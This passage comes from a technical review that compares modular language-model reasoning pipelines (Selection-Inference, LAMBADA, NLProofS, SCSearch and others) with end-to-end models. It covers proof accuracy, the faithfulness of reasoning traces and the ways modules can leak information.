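| "Anne is nice" and 3, so "Anne is happy" | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 | min(0.88, 0.93, 1) = 0.88 |
| 1 and 5, so "Anne is happy" | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.47 | min(0.47, 1, 1) = 0.47 |

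The prover gives the shortcut in the last row a high score because it reaches the goal immediately. The verifier gives it a score near zero, so the two-step proof wins by 0.88 to 0.47.

The search begins with a proof that the prover writes without revising earlier steps. If that proof is the shortcut, the goal starts with a score of 0.47. In each round, the program picks part of what it has built so far, has the prover suggest next steps and scores them. It accepts a step only if the conclusion is new or the step raises the conclusion's score. When the program finds the two-step route, that route replaces the shortcut and the goal's score rises to 0.88. Better support for "Anne is nice" would also update the scores of the statements that depend on it. The search ends when a round produces no improvement.

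Beam search can't repair a proof like this, because it permanently discards everything outside the beam. The minimum rule also prevents circular proofs, because a conclusion never scores higher than the statements it depends on and so can't raise the score of one of its own premises.

Taking the minimum doesn't account for how the risk of error grows with the length of a proof. Ten steps that each score 0.9 give a proof that scores 0.9. If each score were the probability that its step is valid, and the steps were independent, the chance that all ten were valid would be about 35%. Yang and colleagues describe the minimum as one simple way to combine scores and leave alternatives to future work.

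### Starting from the goal

Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, use only backward chaining. Their system, from Google Research, makes use of four modules, each of which is the same large language model, PaLM, with a different prompt and a few worked examples:

- **Fact Check** looks for a given fact that proves or disproves the current goal. It first picks the most relevant fact and then judges whether that fact settles the matter. If it doesn't, the module tries one more fact.
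- **Rule Selection** identifies what each rule concludes and picks the rules whose conclusions match the goal.
- **Goal Decomposition** turns the conditions of a chosen rule into new goals, called sub-goals.
- **Sign Agreement** checks whether the rule supports the goal or its opposite. If sentence 3 were "Nice people are not happy", proving that Anne is nice would disprove that she is happy.

An ordinary program calls the modules and limits how many rules it can apply in a row. With a limit of two, the search for Anne goes like this:

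| Current goal | Rules left | Fact Check | Rule Selection | Sub-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anne is happy" | 2 | Unknown | Sentence 3 | "Anne is nice" |
| "Anne is nice" | 1 | Unknown | Sentence 2 | "Anne is kind" |
| "Anne is kind" | 0 | Proved by sentence 1 | | |

The program then works back up the table. Anne is kind, so she is nice, so she is happy. It never checks whether she is loud, because no rule about loud people leads to the goal.

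When several rules match, the program tries the shortest first, since short rules tend to have fewer conditions. It has to prove every condition of a rule, so it moves on to the next rule as soon as one condition fails.

Kazemi and colleagues argue that this makes selection much easier, and illustrate it with a different puzzle about Anne. The goal is "Anne is white." The puzzle has seven facts, including that she is cold, kind, green and round, and five rules, such as "Cold, red people are white" and "Cold, round people are white." In forward chaining, the system has to find a rule and two facts that fit together among 105 combinations (five rules times 21 pairs of facts).

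Selection-Inference avoids checking all the combinations by picking one sentence at a time, but it can't undo a bad first pick. If it starts with the rule about cold, red people, no fact will complete the step, because nothing in the puzzle makes Anne red. This may also have caused the invalid step about Gary. LAMBADA would have split the rule about red and kind people into two sub-goals, "Gary is red" and "Gary is kind", and required a proof of each.

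To prove "Anne is white", LAMBADA tries the rules in order. Anne is cold but not red, so the first rule fails. She is nice but not blue, so the second fails. Under the third rule, kind, green people are white, and she is both. Kazemi and colleagues write that a forward system needs the rule about cold, round people to prove this, but their puzzle has three proofs. Their argument still holds, since LAMBADA finds one after checking only six conditions.

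Deciding when to stop is also easier and doesn't require a model trained to make that decision. A backward search for a sub-goal ends when a fact settles it, no rule leads to it, or the search reaches its depth limit. The program also abandons a branch if a sub-goal repeats a goal it is already trying to prove. If every branch fails, it answers "Unknown".

LAMBADA runs its four modules without hiding the goal from the system, but it is less exposed to the trade-off that Yang and colleagues describe because a sub-goal is something to prove, not a conclusion that later steps can rely on. An invented sub-goal is usually harmless because the facts won't support it. Other kinds of mistakes are dangerous. For example, if Goal Decomposition dropped "red" from the rule about cold, red people, the program would accept a false proof as soon as it found that Anne is cold.

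Backward chaining needs a definite statement to prove, so LAMBADA can judge whether Fiona is green but can't answer "What color is Fiona?" It handles only facts and if-then rules, and it can't use proof by contradiction. Each call to the language model depends on the result of the one before, so the program can't easily run them in parallel.

### Does the direction matter?

In principle, backward chaining works well when few rules lead to the goal, and forward chaining when few conclusions follow from the premises. Searching from both ends can be better than either. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) explains that if each statement leads to *b* others and the shortest proof has *D* steps, a blind search from one end takes about *b*^*D* attempts, while two searches that meet in the middle take about 2*b*^(*D*/2). With 10 options per step and a six-step proof,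 that is about 2,000 attempts instead of a million.

More recent systems differ in whether they reason forward from the premises or backward from the goal. In *From Hypothesis to Premises*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that forward plans written by GPT-4 often used unnecessary premises, and they built a system that starts from the goal. It stops when a premise supports or contradicts the current statement, or when it runs out of steps. But the language model receives all the premises every time it reasons, so the system does not control what each step depends on.

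*LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) keeps forward chaining but makes the selection easier in another way. The system starts from one fact and finds the rules whose conditions that fact at least partly meets. If a rule has another condition, the system looks for the missing fact among the given and derived facts, and drops the rule if it finds none. Starting from "Gary is kind", it would find the rule about red and kind people, look for "Gary is red", and drop the rule because that fact is missing.

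LogicTree uses a simple program, without a language model, to rank which facts and rules to try first. The program ranks facts higher if they are about the same subject as the goal or connect to many rules, and ranks rules higher if they share words with the goal. He and Roy report that LogicTree produced more correct proofs than LAMBADA when both systems used the same language models. This suggests that much of LAMBADA's advantage over Selection-Inference may come from choosing a rule and then looking for each missing fact, which a system can do in either direction.

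### Where each system uses the goal

The table shows which parts of each system have access to the goal. In LAMBADA and in MetGen's backward steps, the goal is the statement the system is currently trying to prove.

| System | Choosing what to combine | Writing a new statement | Judging the result | Deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCSearch | Yes, with a goal-aware heuristic | No | No separate check of validity | Yes |
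| MetGen | Yes | Only in backward steps | Yes | Yes, to match the target |
| Creswell and Shanahan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| NLProofS | Yes | Yes | Prover's score: yes; verifier's score: no | No, it stops when scores no longer improve |
| LAMBADA | Yes | Yes, for sub-goals | Yes | Yes |
| LogicTree | Yes, to rank facts and rules | No | No separate check of validity | Yes |

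## Do separated pipelines produce sounder steps and better answers?

In 2022 experiments, pipelines with separate modules usually wrote sounder steps than end-to-end models of similar size. Their answers improved less consistently, and much of that improvement came from other features added at the same time, such as extra training data, a search or a verifier. Most of the systems used models with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so their scores are useful mainly for comparing designs.

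### Steps judged by hand

Three groups had people judge steps from EntailmentBank proofs with distractors. Each compared its pipeline with a T5 model that writes the whole tree at once, as EntailmentWriter does. The table shows the percentage of steps the judges accepted as valid.

| Pipeline | Size of T5 | Single shot | Partial version of the pipeline | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCSearch | 3 billion | 65.0 | 74.0 (without extra training data) | 82.3 |
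| MetGen | 770 million | 38 | not reported | 70 |
| NLProofS | 770 million | 43 | 65 (without search or verifier) | 77 |

The rows aren't comparable with one another because the groups used different standards. For SCSearch, a step passed if a reader could infer its conclusion with minimal extra knowledge. MetGen's judges also rejected steps that only repeated a premise, which single-shot models often write.

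Bostrom and colleagues took 100 steps from each of their three systems and shuffled them. Three annotators then judged every step without knowing which system had produced it. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The version that scored 74.0% learned to draw conclusions by training on 2,762 EntailmentBank steps. The full system first trained on about 120,000 single deductions that a program had generated from Wikipedia sentences. So about half of the 17-point gain over the single-shot model came from this extra data. The other nine points could be partly due to chance, since each score is based on only 100 steps.

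It is debatable whether a system needs a separate step model to benefit from this training data. A separate step model can learn from isolated deductions, which a program can produce in bulk, while a model that writes whole trees normally learns from whole trees, which people have to write. But Bostrom and colleagues could have trained their single-shot model on the Wikipedia deductions as one-step trees before training it on whole trees. They did not try this, so it is unknown how much of the gain required a separate module.

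In MetGen, similar data made little difference. When Hong and colleagues left out the Wikipedia training, the modules' accuracy on single steps fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. A clearer sign that separation helped is that only 2% of MetGen's steps needed an uncited premise, compared with 17% of the single-shot model's. One would expect this difference because MetGen's modules receive only the premises they cite.

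NLProofS reached 77% without this input restriction, relying on its verifier instead. Filtering out bad steps can therefore make a proof sounder even if it can't guarantee that each conclusion came from the cited premises.

### From sound steps to sound proofs

One invalid step is enough to spoil a proof. Bostrom and colleagues estimated how many trees would be free of errors from the share of valid steps, *v*. If errors are equally likely at every step and independent of one another, a tree with *n* steps has no errors with probability *v*ⁿ. For *N* trees with *n*₁ to *n*_N steps, the expected share without errors is

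(*v*^*n*₁ + *v*^*n*₂ + … + *v*^*n*_N) / *N*.

A three-step tree has a 55% chance of being sound when *v* is 0.82 and a 27% chance when *v* is 0.65. Averaged over the tree lengths in the experiment, the chance given by the formula is about 58% for SCSearch and 35% for the single-shot model.

These are estimates, and nobody checked the whole trees. Errors probably cluster, because one bad conclusion tends to cause another. SCSearch once produced the garbled premise that offspring "will inherit a scar on both knees except not both knees", and then concluded from it that parents will inherit a scar on both knees. With clustering, the same number of errors would affect fewer trees, so the true shares of error-free trees may be higher for both systems.

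The estimate also leaves out the goals that SCSearch failed to prove. With distractors, SCSearch reached 52.9% of the provable goals, while the single-shot model finished a tree for every goal. If 58% of SCSearch's completed proofs were sound, it gave a sound proof for about 31% of all provable goals, compared with 35% for the single-shot model. This rough calculation somewhat understates SCSearch's result, because its strict test for reaching the goal rejects some successful proofs. Even so, the main benefit of SCSearch may be that users can put more trust in the proofs it completes, not that it produces more sound ones. It reports when it fails to reach a goal, whereas the single-shot model ends every tree at the goal even when the proof is unsound.

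Hong and colleagues had three students judge whole trees from each system for 100 questions. The comparison included an iterative version of EntailmentWriter, in which a single model writes one step at a time but still has the goal and every premise in its input.

| System | Valid trees, no distractors (%) | Valid trees, with distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, single shot | 46 | 26 |
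| EntailmentWriter, iterative | 47 | 35 |
| MetGen | 53 | 39 |

With distractors, MetGen produced 13 more valid trees than the single-shot model, but generating trees iteratively accounted for nine of them. Separate modules and a controller added only four, which could easily be chance in a sample of 100.

This is a modest result for a system that nearly doubled the share of valid steps. One reason is that valid steps don't make a valid tree if a necessary fact is missing, and MetGen found exactly the facts in the reference tree for only 46% of the problems with distractors. MetGen also allows only two premises per step. Where another model combines three facts in one step, MetGen needs two, and either can be wrong.

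### What the controller and the verifier contributed

The controller's most important job was choosing the right facts. Hong and colleagues replaced MetGen's trained controller with a simple rule that guided the search using a standard measure of sentence similarity. Without distractors, the share of trees that matched the reference fell from 37.0% to 28.8%. With distractors, it fell from 28.0% to 3.2%, and the share with exactly the right facts fell from 48.6% to 3.2%. Removing the backward steps lowered performance by only one point, so in this system the direction of reasoning mattered far less than ignoring irrelevant premises.

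SCSearch depended on its heuristic in the same way. Bostrom and colleagues counted how many provable goals it reached with each method of ranking pairs:

| Heuristic | Goals reached, no distractors (%) | Goals reached, with distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 33.5 | 5.3 |
| Words shared by the two sentences | 19.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus words shared with the goal | 31.7 | 26.5 |
| Trained network without the goal | 28.2 | 7.9 |
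| Trained network with the goal | 45.0 | 47.4 |

When distractors were present, even counting shared words worked better than a trained network if the count included the goal and the network was not given it.

Yang and colleagues reported that NLProofS achieved a new best result on EntailmentBank with distractors. Its output matched the reference tree for 33.3% of the questions, up from 27.7% for MetGen and 20.9% for the published EntailmentWriter of the same size. They also removed parts of the system one at a time, which lets readers trace where the gain came from.

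| System | Trees matching the reference (%) |
|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, as published | 20.9 |
| Their own single-shot model | 27.1 |
| One step at a time, no search | 31.8 |
| With search, using only the prover's score | 31.9 |
| With search, using only the verifier's score | 29.7 |
| With search, using both scores | 33.3 |

Half of the 12-point improvement over EntailmentWriter came from training a better single-shot model. Writing one step at a time added almost five points. The search and the verifier together added 1.5 points, about as much as results varied between training runs.

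The verifier seems more useful when people judge the steps than when they are scored automatically. The share of steps judged valid rose from 65% to 77% when the researchers added search and verification to the stepwise model. The automatic score can miss this kind of gain because a valid step gets no credit if it isn't the one the annotator wrote.

EntailmentBank also never requires a system to reject a goal, but RuleTaker does. To answer a RuleTaker question, NLProofS tries to prove both the statement and its negation, and a simple classifier compares the scores of the two proofs. NLProofS answered 99.3% of the questions correctly with the verifier's score and 67.0% without it. The prover was trained only on valid steps, so it had never learned to give bad proofs low scores. Bostrom and colleagues found the same weakness in their confidence test.

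Yang and colleagues then looked for the remaining bottleneck by giving parts of the system access to the reference trees. When they always added the correct next steps to the prover's suggestions, the share of matching trees in a validation set rose from 37.1% to 66.3%. When they instead made the verifier give every correct step a perfect score, the share rose only to 37.9%, because a verifier can't select a good step that the prover never suggests. They also gave GPT-3 and Codex, two much larger OpenAI models, seven worked examples and had them write whole proofs, which matched the reference in only 12.3% and 14.4% of cases, respectively.

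These systems all received a short list of premises. In EntailmentBank's hardest task, where a system must instead find the facts in the whole collection, MetGen matched 8.6% of the reference trees and NLProofS matched 6.9%. The main reason for these low scores is that, for 68% of the questions, the 25 sentences retrieved from the collection may not have included every fact the proof needed.

### A classifier that beat the search

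A pipeline may not be necessary for someone who only wants to know whether a goal is provable. Bostrom and colleagues trained an end-to-end T5 to write "T" or "F" before its tree. It separated provable from unprovable goals better than SCSearch did, with an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.91 without distractors and 0.95 against 0.85 with them.

Yang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this test. They found that the unprovable goals shared few words with the premises, and that a simple classifier could use this to pick them out almost perfectly. They seem to have used an earlier version of the data, since the scores they quote differ from the final ones and they describe the unprovable goals as randomly chosen. In the final version, Bostrom and colleagues chose unprovable goals worded like the premises. The T5 classifier still did very well on them, so either some clue remained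 or the classifier really could recognize a provable goal.

### The gain from 3% to 59%

Selection-Inference shows the most striking improvement in answers. Creswell and colleagues tested it on ten sets of puzzles, five from ProofWriter and five from bAbI, a collection of short questions on topics such as where people went and which animals fear each other. Every system used a Gopher model with five worked examples in its prompt and no further training.

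| Method | 7 billion parameters (%) | 280 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the answer directly | 2.94 | 31.19 |
| Chain of thought | 41.32 | 44.03 |
| Chooses from a list of answers | 57.31 | 51.45 |
| Selection-Inference | 58.75 | not tested |

The contrast between the model's 2.94% and Selection-Inference's 58.75% is misleading. Random guessing between "true" and "false" would score about 50% on the ProofWriter puzzles, so a model that scores almost nothing has failed to write its answers in the expected form, which the scoring required it to match exactly. When the researchers instead took the possible answer to which the same model assigned the highest probability, it scored 57.31%, almost as much as Selection-Inference.

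Creswell and colleagues point out that choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer. But Selection-Inference had two advantages of its own. For ProofWriter, a program answered "true" if one of the system's conclusions matched the statement and "false" otherwise. A run that proved nothing therefore answered "false", which would be right about half the time because the dataset pairs statements with their negations. The system also ran for exactly as many steps as the proof was known to need.

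Chain of thought is a fairer comparison, because it used the same examples and also wrote out its reasoning. Selection-Inference beat it by 17 points when both used the same small model, and by 15 points when chain of thought used a model 40 times larger. Some of that lead may come from formatting, since chain-of-thought answers also had to match exactly. On ProofWriter, Selection-Inference's advantage shrank as the proofs got longer.

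Fine-tuning both Selection-Inference modules raised accuracy on ProofWriter from 57.93% to 78.95%, but the researchers compared this score only with models that had no fine-tuning. To compare the reasoning steps, they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model to write all the steps in one go. Its steps overlapped less with the reference proofs than those of Selection-Inference. Most of its steps were correct, but they were often out of order or repeated.

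### One model or two, with the same halter

Creswell and Shanahan later ran a better-controlled comparison with Chinchilla, another 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They compared a system in which separate modules picked premises and drew conclusions with one in which a single fine-tuned model wrote both. In both systems, the same kind of halter turned the last conclusion into an answer. They tested each system with and without a search guided by the value function. The first four columns of numbers show accuracy, and the last shows how often the reasoning included a "fact" that was not among the premises.

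| System | ProofWriter, overall (%) | ProofWriter, depth 5 (%) | EntailmentBank, no distractors (%) | EntailmentBank, with distractors (%) | Problems with invented facts, with distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 79.9 | 44.6 | 78.5 | 60.3 | 23 |
| Separate modules | 78.3 | 38.4 | 72.4 | 55.9 | 0 |
| One model with search | 85.4 | 56.8 | 82.9 | 76.2 | 40 |
| Separate modules with search | 88.1 | 63.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 0 |

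Without search, separating the modules made the answers slightly worse in every comparison. Search improved both systems, especially on long proofs and problems with distractors. With search, the separate modules did better than the combined system on ProofWriter but worse on EntailmentBank with distractors. A value function trained on EntailmentBank's science questions also helped on ProofWriter, where it raised the separate modules' accuracy to 88.0%, almost as high as one trained on ProofWriter itself did.

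These results also show that the halter accounts for most of the larger gaps Creswell and Shanahan report between their pipeline and the weaker baseline. That baseline, a model that wrote a proof and then its own answer, scored 65.4% on ProofWriter and 7.8% on EntailmentBank with distractors. A single model that wrote only the proof and left the answer to the halter scored 79.9% and 60.3%.

The separate modules had one clear benefit: they almost never invented facts. The single model did so in 23% of problems with distractors, and search raised this to 40%, perhaps because a made-up fact can make a step more convincing. But the difference may come from the selection module's use of sentence labels rather than from separation. EntailmentWriter also uses labels, but a single model writes the whole tree. When the researchers extended it to answer questions, it invented facts in 3% of problems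 without distractors and in none with them. On ProofWriter, no system invented facts in more than 4% of problems at any depth.

### Taking away the premises

If an answer depends on reasoning from the premises, a system should fail when it doesn't have the right ones. Creswell and Shanahan tested this on two datasets. For EntailmentBank, they replaced the facts with those from another question. For ProofWriter, they kept the rules needed for the proof but removed all the facts, so no valid proof was possible. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

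| System | EntailmentBank, right facts | EntailmentBank, wrong facts | ProofWriter, complete | ProofWriter, rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules and halter | 72.4 | 9.4 | 78.3 | 29.5 |
| One model writes proof and answer | 64.6 | 30.0 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| EntailmentWriter with answer | 50.0 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 |

Creswell and Shanahan conclude that only their own system reliably uses its reasoning, while the others take shortcuts. Their results support this less strongly than it might seem. On EntailmentBank, where each question has four choices, the two baselines did about as well with the wrong facts as they would have by guessing (about 25%). Their accuracy was 35 and 27 points higher with the right facts, so they were using those facts.

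The separate system could score far below chance because it could answer "Unknown", which counted as wrong. "Unknown" is the right answer when the premises are useless, and getting it is helpful to a user. But the baselines couldn't give that answer, so the test doesn't show what they would have done with the option.

On ProofWriter, EntailmentWriter was close to guessing even with the complete premises, so removing the facts barely lowered its accuracy. The other baseline still scored 61.2% without the facts, somewhat above chance. The researchers suspect that it looked for a rule whose conclusion resembled the question.

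The separate system may have done something similar. It answered "Unknown" in 69.7% of the cases and "true" or "false" in the other 30.3%. Since 29.5% of its answers were correct, about 97% of its "true" or "false" answers must have been right, even though no valid proof existed. The inference module probably drew a rule's conclusion without the facts to support it, as it did when it concluded that Gary was smart. Those answers depended on the trace, as the design requires, but the trace was unsound.

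It is also unclear which part of the system made the difference. The obvious comparison is to have a single model write the proof and the halter give the answer, because that setup can also answer "Unknown". Creswell and Shanahan did not include it in these tests.

### Unfamiliar words and faster proofs

Splitting the work may also help a system handle puzzles that differ from its training data. Sanyal and colleagues trained FaiRR and the iterative ProofWriter on puzzles up to depth 3, then compared them on test puzzles after replacing words with ones that had not occurred in training.

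| Test puzzles | ProofWriter, correct answers (%) | FaiRR, correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| New names | 89.6 | 96.8 |
| New adjectives | 97.8 | 96.7 |
| New names and adjectives | 94.8 | 95.4 |

ProofWriter was slightly better on the original puzzles, leading by about three points at depth 3. FaiRR did much better on puzzles with new names, especially on longer proofs. At depth 3, it answered 89.8% of those questions correctly, compared with 72.7% for ProofWriter.

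Sanyal and colleagues explain that FaiRR's modules have less opportunity to exploit accidental patterns because each receives only part of the puzzle. This should also have helped with new adjectives, but FaiRR scored a point below ProofWriter on those. Oddly, ProofWriter also did better when both names and adjectives were new than when only the names were. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that FaiRR relies less on familiar names.

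FaiRR was also 3.5 times faster than ProofWriter on average, although its three neural modules have to run one after another. Its composer processes a few sentences at a time instead of the whole puzzle, but much of the speed comes from giving its selectors the goal, which a single model could also use. Nearly all of FaiRR's conclusions were needed for the proof, whereas many of ProofWriter's were not. The tradeoff was that FaiRR missed about 5% of the necessary conclusions in the deepest puzzles, while ProofWriter missed none.

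### Results with a much larger model

The largest model in these experiments was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Kazemi and colleagues used it for LAMBADA and for two competing methods, chain of thought and Selection-Inference. All three methods used worked examples in prompts, without fine-tuning. The researchers report LAMBADA's advantage as a relative gain, so a 44% gain would mean, for example, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 72%.

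| Test | Gain over chain of thought | Gain over Selection-Inference |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter with "Unknown" answers, depth 5 | 44% | 56% |
| PrOntoQA, depth 5 | 37% | 113% |
| ProofWriter puzzles reworded by people | 43% | not tested |

PrOntoQA consists of puzzles about fictional characters in which several lines of reasoning look promising but only one leads to the goal. Judging by the figures, Selection-Inference scored below chain of thought on both datasets where the researchers tested it, although it had scored higher than chain of thought with the small Gopher model. On the hardest PrOntoQA puzzles, Selection-Inference did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer.

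Separating selection from inference did little good when the selection was poor. One problem was that Selection-Inference repeated conclusions. Among the depth-5 puzzles it wrongly answered with "Unknown", it drew five different conclusions in only 29% of cases and the same conclusion five times in 7%. Its later steps also failed more often than its earlier ones, as the list of sentences to choose from grew.

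Chain of thought had particular trouble recognizing that a statement was unprovable. When Kazemi and colleagues removed the "Unknown" questions, its accuracy was competitive with LAMBADA's and barely fell on longer proofs. But when they checked its reasoning by hand on 50 depth-5 questions it had answered correctly, only 28% of the proofs were correct. In 48%, the model had invented facts or rules, which mostly served as shortcuts to the right answer. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct.

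The LAMBADA paper also tested a version of the chain-of-thought prompt that reasoned backward from the goal, which helps separate the effect of LAMBADA's modules from that of its direction. PaLM's answers were about as accurate as with the forward version, but substantially fewer of its proofs were correct. Backward chaining did not help PaLM when it had to manage the whole search in one piece of text. This result is also the strongest evidence in these experiments that even a very large model can answer accurately while reasoning badly.

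To achieve this gain, LAMBADA made many calls to PaLM for each question, whereas chain of thought needs one. Selection-Inference made 3.8 times as many calls as LAMBADA at depth 1 and 11.8 times as many at depth 5.

Kazemi and colleagues also tested LAMBADA's modules with smaller versions of PaLM. At 62 billion parameters, the modules that decompose goals and compare signs worked about as well as before, but the two that search through the facts and rules became much less accurate. At 8 billion, all four got much worse, and some scored close to chance. They suggest that small models need the work divided into finer pieces, and that stronger models could manage with coarser ones.

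## What can still go wrong when every step is open to inspection?

Bostrom and colleagues argue that a bad step in an SCSearch tree is easy to find, because each conclusion depends only on the sentences directly below it. A reader can check a step without knowing anything about the network that generated it. But the tree doesn't record why the system combined two particular sentences rather than others. Selection modules, heuristics and value functions are neural networks too, and they output only a label or a score, with no reasons.

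### A valid proof from half the evidence

Suppose a system has to decide whether a bridge is safe to open, and it receives four premises:

1. The bridge passed its load test in March.
2. A bridge that has passed its load test is safe to open.
3. Inspectors found a cracked beam in June.
4. A bridge with a cracked beam is not safe to open.

Sentences 1 and 2 imply that the bridge is safe, while sentences 3 and 4 imply that it isn't. If the selection module picks 1 and 2, the inference module correctly concludes that the bridge is safe, and the halter answers "True". The trace is connected and its only step is valid, so it meets all of Creswell and Shanahan's definitions, but it is dangerously misleading. The inference module can't detect the conflict because it never receives sentences 3 and 4, and neither will a person who reads only the trace.

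Real evidence often conflicts as these premises do, and people usually want an answer that weighs all of it, although a logician would object that a proof from contradictory premises is worthless.

The selection module receives the question and every premise, so it could compute a likely answer before its first pick and then pick sentences that support it. The final answer would still depend on the trace, but the module would have built the trace to justify a guess it had already made and that the trace doesn't show. Creswell and Shanahan's test with the wrong premises can't rule this out, because a system that works this way would also fail when the supporting sentences are missing.

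One partial remedy is to also look for a proof of the opposite, as NLProofS does on RuleTaker questions. For the bridge, this could find both proofs and reveal the conflict. It wouldn't show which proof to believe, and it requires a question with a clear opposite.

### Information that gets past the restrictions

The inference module can still add knowledge from its training. For example, given the premises that a bridge has a cracked beam and that it carries heavy trucks, the module might conclude that the bridge is unsafe, which doesn't follow from the premises alone. A reader may well miss the gap because they fill it with the same background knowledge. Such additions are easier to notice when the rules are invented, such as "Kind people are green", than when the subject is ordinary.

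The halter is another possible leak because its input includes the question when it determines whether it can answer. If it learned the answer in training, it could output "Yes" even when the latest conclusion is irrelevant. It then has to name the closest answer choice, even if none is close.

Creswell and Shanahan's own results suggest that something like this happens. In their test with the wrong facts, the system still gave the right answer to 9.4% of the science questions. There are four choices per question, so if these were blind guesses, the halter must have wrongly claimed to know the answer to more than a third of the questions. If it claimed to know less often than that, its guesses were better than chance, and some knowledge must have come from outside the proof. (A few of the borrowed facts may also have been relevant by luck.)

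### When a module's name is wrong

Calling a network an "inference module" doesn't ensure that it makes inferences. Researchers had already run into this problem with neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016 and which others later applied to questions about both images and text. These systems turn a sentence into a short program whose operations are small neural networks. For "All the dogs are black", the program is:

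`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The "find" module should locate every dog in the picture, and "filter" should keep only the black ones. The program then counts both groups and compares the totals. Both modules assign a probability to each candidate region of the image, so a researcher can see which regions each one selected.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether the modules do these jobs. Their system judged whether a sentence correctly described a pair of images. They gave it the correct program for each sentence, so no failure could come from a bad program, and trained all the modules together on the final answers. In one example, the system correctly answered that not all the dogs were black, but the "find" module had missed one of the dogs because it had taken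 over part of the filtering.

To measure how common such failures were, experts marked the correct regions for 536 examples. The researchers scored the modules with F1, which combines the share of chosen regions that were correct with the share of correct regions that were chosen. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the candidate regions didn't always fit the objects.

| Version of the system | Correct answers (%) | F1 of the modules |
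|---|---|---|
| No separate modules | 71.7 | not applicable |
| "Count" also receives image features | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| "Count" only adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| "Count" also allows for overlapping regions | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with restricted words and pretrained modules | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The system in the second row answered almost as well as one with no modules, but its modules were nearly useless as an explanation. Its "count" module had access to the image features, so it could find objects without relying on the "find" module. In one case it correctly counted three objects even though the probabilities from "find" were meaningless. Removing the image features from "count" made the other modules perform more of their intended functions.

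The "restricted words" in the last row addressed a less obvious leak. In the phrase "red car", the "find" module is supposed to use only the word "car". But the system represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the whole sentence, so the numbers for "car" may also carry the information that it is red. "Find" can then look for red cars, leaving nothing for "filter" to remove. Subramanian and colleagues prevented this by removing the other words before computing the numbers. Selection-Inference doesn't have this particular leak, because its modules exchange plain sentences, which the inference module processes afresh.

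A missing module can cause the same trouble. In a version for questions about paragraphs of text, the researchers removed the modules for sorting and comparing. To answer a question about the longest touchdown, the "find" module then had to pick out the longest one itself, although its job was to find every touchdown.

Training the parts separately, as Creswell and Shanahan did, avoids rewarding one module for doing another's work. Evidence from neural module networks suggests that this helps but isn't enough. When Subramanian and colleagues first trained "find" and "filter" on their own tasks, F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.36, and it reached 0.47 only when they also restricted the words. But they then trained everything together on final answers, so they didn't test full separation. In the text version, extra training on the correct outputs of some modules reduced the error in the modules' outputs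 from 11.2 to 6.5 on their scale, with no loss in answer quality.

A module trained separately also learns only what its examples contain, which is probably why Creswell and Shanahan's inference module produced the unsupported conclusion about Gary.

Modules that do their named jobs also don't always make a better system. On images, Subramanian and colleagues found that the version whose modules were least faithful to their named jobs tended to perform best on unfamiliar kinds of programs. On text, they found the opposite. A system trained on questions about maximums scored 78.3 on questions about minimums when its modules received extra supervision, and 32.3 when they did not.

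### Bad steps and disputed endings

SCSearch's step model doesn't receive the goal and is trained separately from the other parts, yet Bostrom and colleagues still found recurring errors. In one, which they call "indiscriminate unification", the model combines premises that don't belong together, such as one about an earthquake and the definition of "rapidly". They suggest using a more selective heuristic, or training the step model on incompatible premises so that it learns to draw more cautious conclusions.

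Errors also build on earlier errors, as when a garbled premise about scars led to the conclusion that parents will inherit a scar on both knees. Bostrom and colleagues say the step model rarely mixed up relationships in this way unless a premise was already bad. The most absurd step in a tree may therefore not be the first error, and a reader has to trace the premises back to find where the errors began.

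People can also disagree about whether a proof has reached its goal. Three annotators judged whether conclusions generated by SCSearch established the goals they were meant to prove. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.54, compared with 0.72 when annotators judged whether single steps were valid. One conclusion was that information in chromosomes causes characteristics to pass from parent to offspring. It is officially labeled as not establishing that children usually resemble their parents, but a reader could reasonably think it does.

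Some conclusions were too badly worded to judge. For example, SCSearch's entailment model accepted "Lichens and soil are similar to being produced by breaking down rocks" as proof that lichens can form soil by breaking down rocks. In other cases the answer depended on context. The model treated "a new moon" on June 30 as "the next new moon", which is correct only if there isn't one sooner. Reading the whole tree doesn't resolve disagreements like these.

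### A million steps without an error

Small error rates add up in long proofs, as the estimate of SCSearch's error-free trees showed. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) responded by dividing the work into even smaller pieces and voting on each one. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third. The player can move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

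Each call to the language model makes a single move. Its prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model writes the next move and the resulting position, which a program passes to the next call.

If each call is correct with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, a run of *s* steps is free of errors with probability *p*ˢ. Even at 99.9% accuracy, the chance of getting through a million steps is practically zero. The program therefore asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same answer. The correct answer then wins a step with probability

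1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ),

and the probability that every step is correct is this number raised to the power *s*. For the 20-disk puzzle with *p* = 0.999, the formula gives:

| Required lead (*k*) | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|
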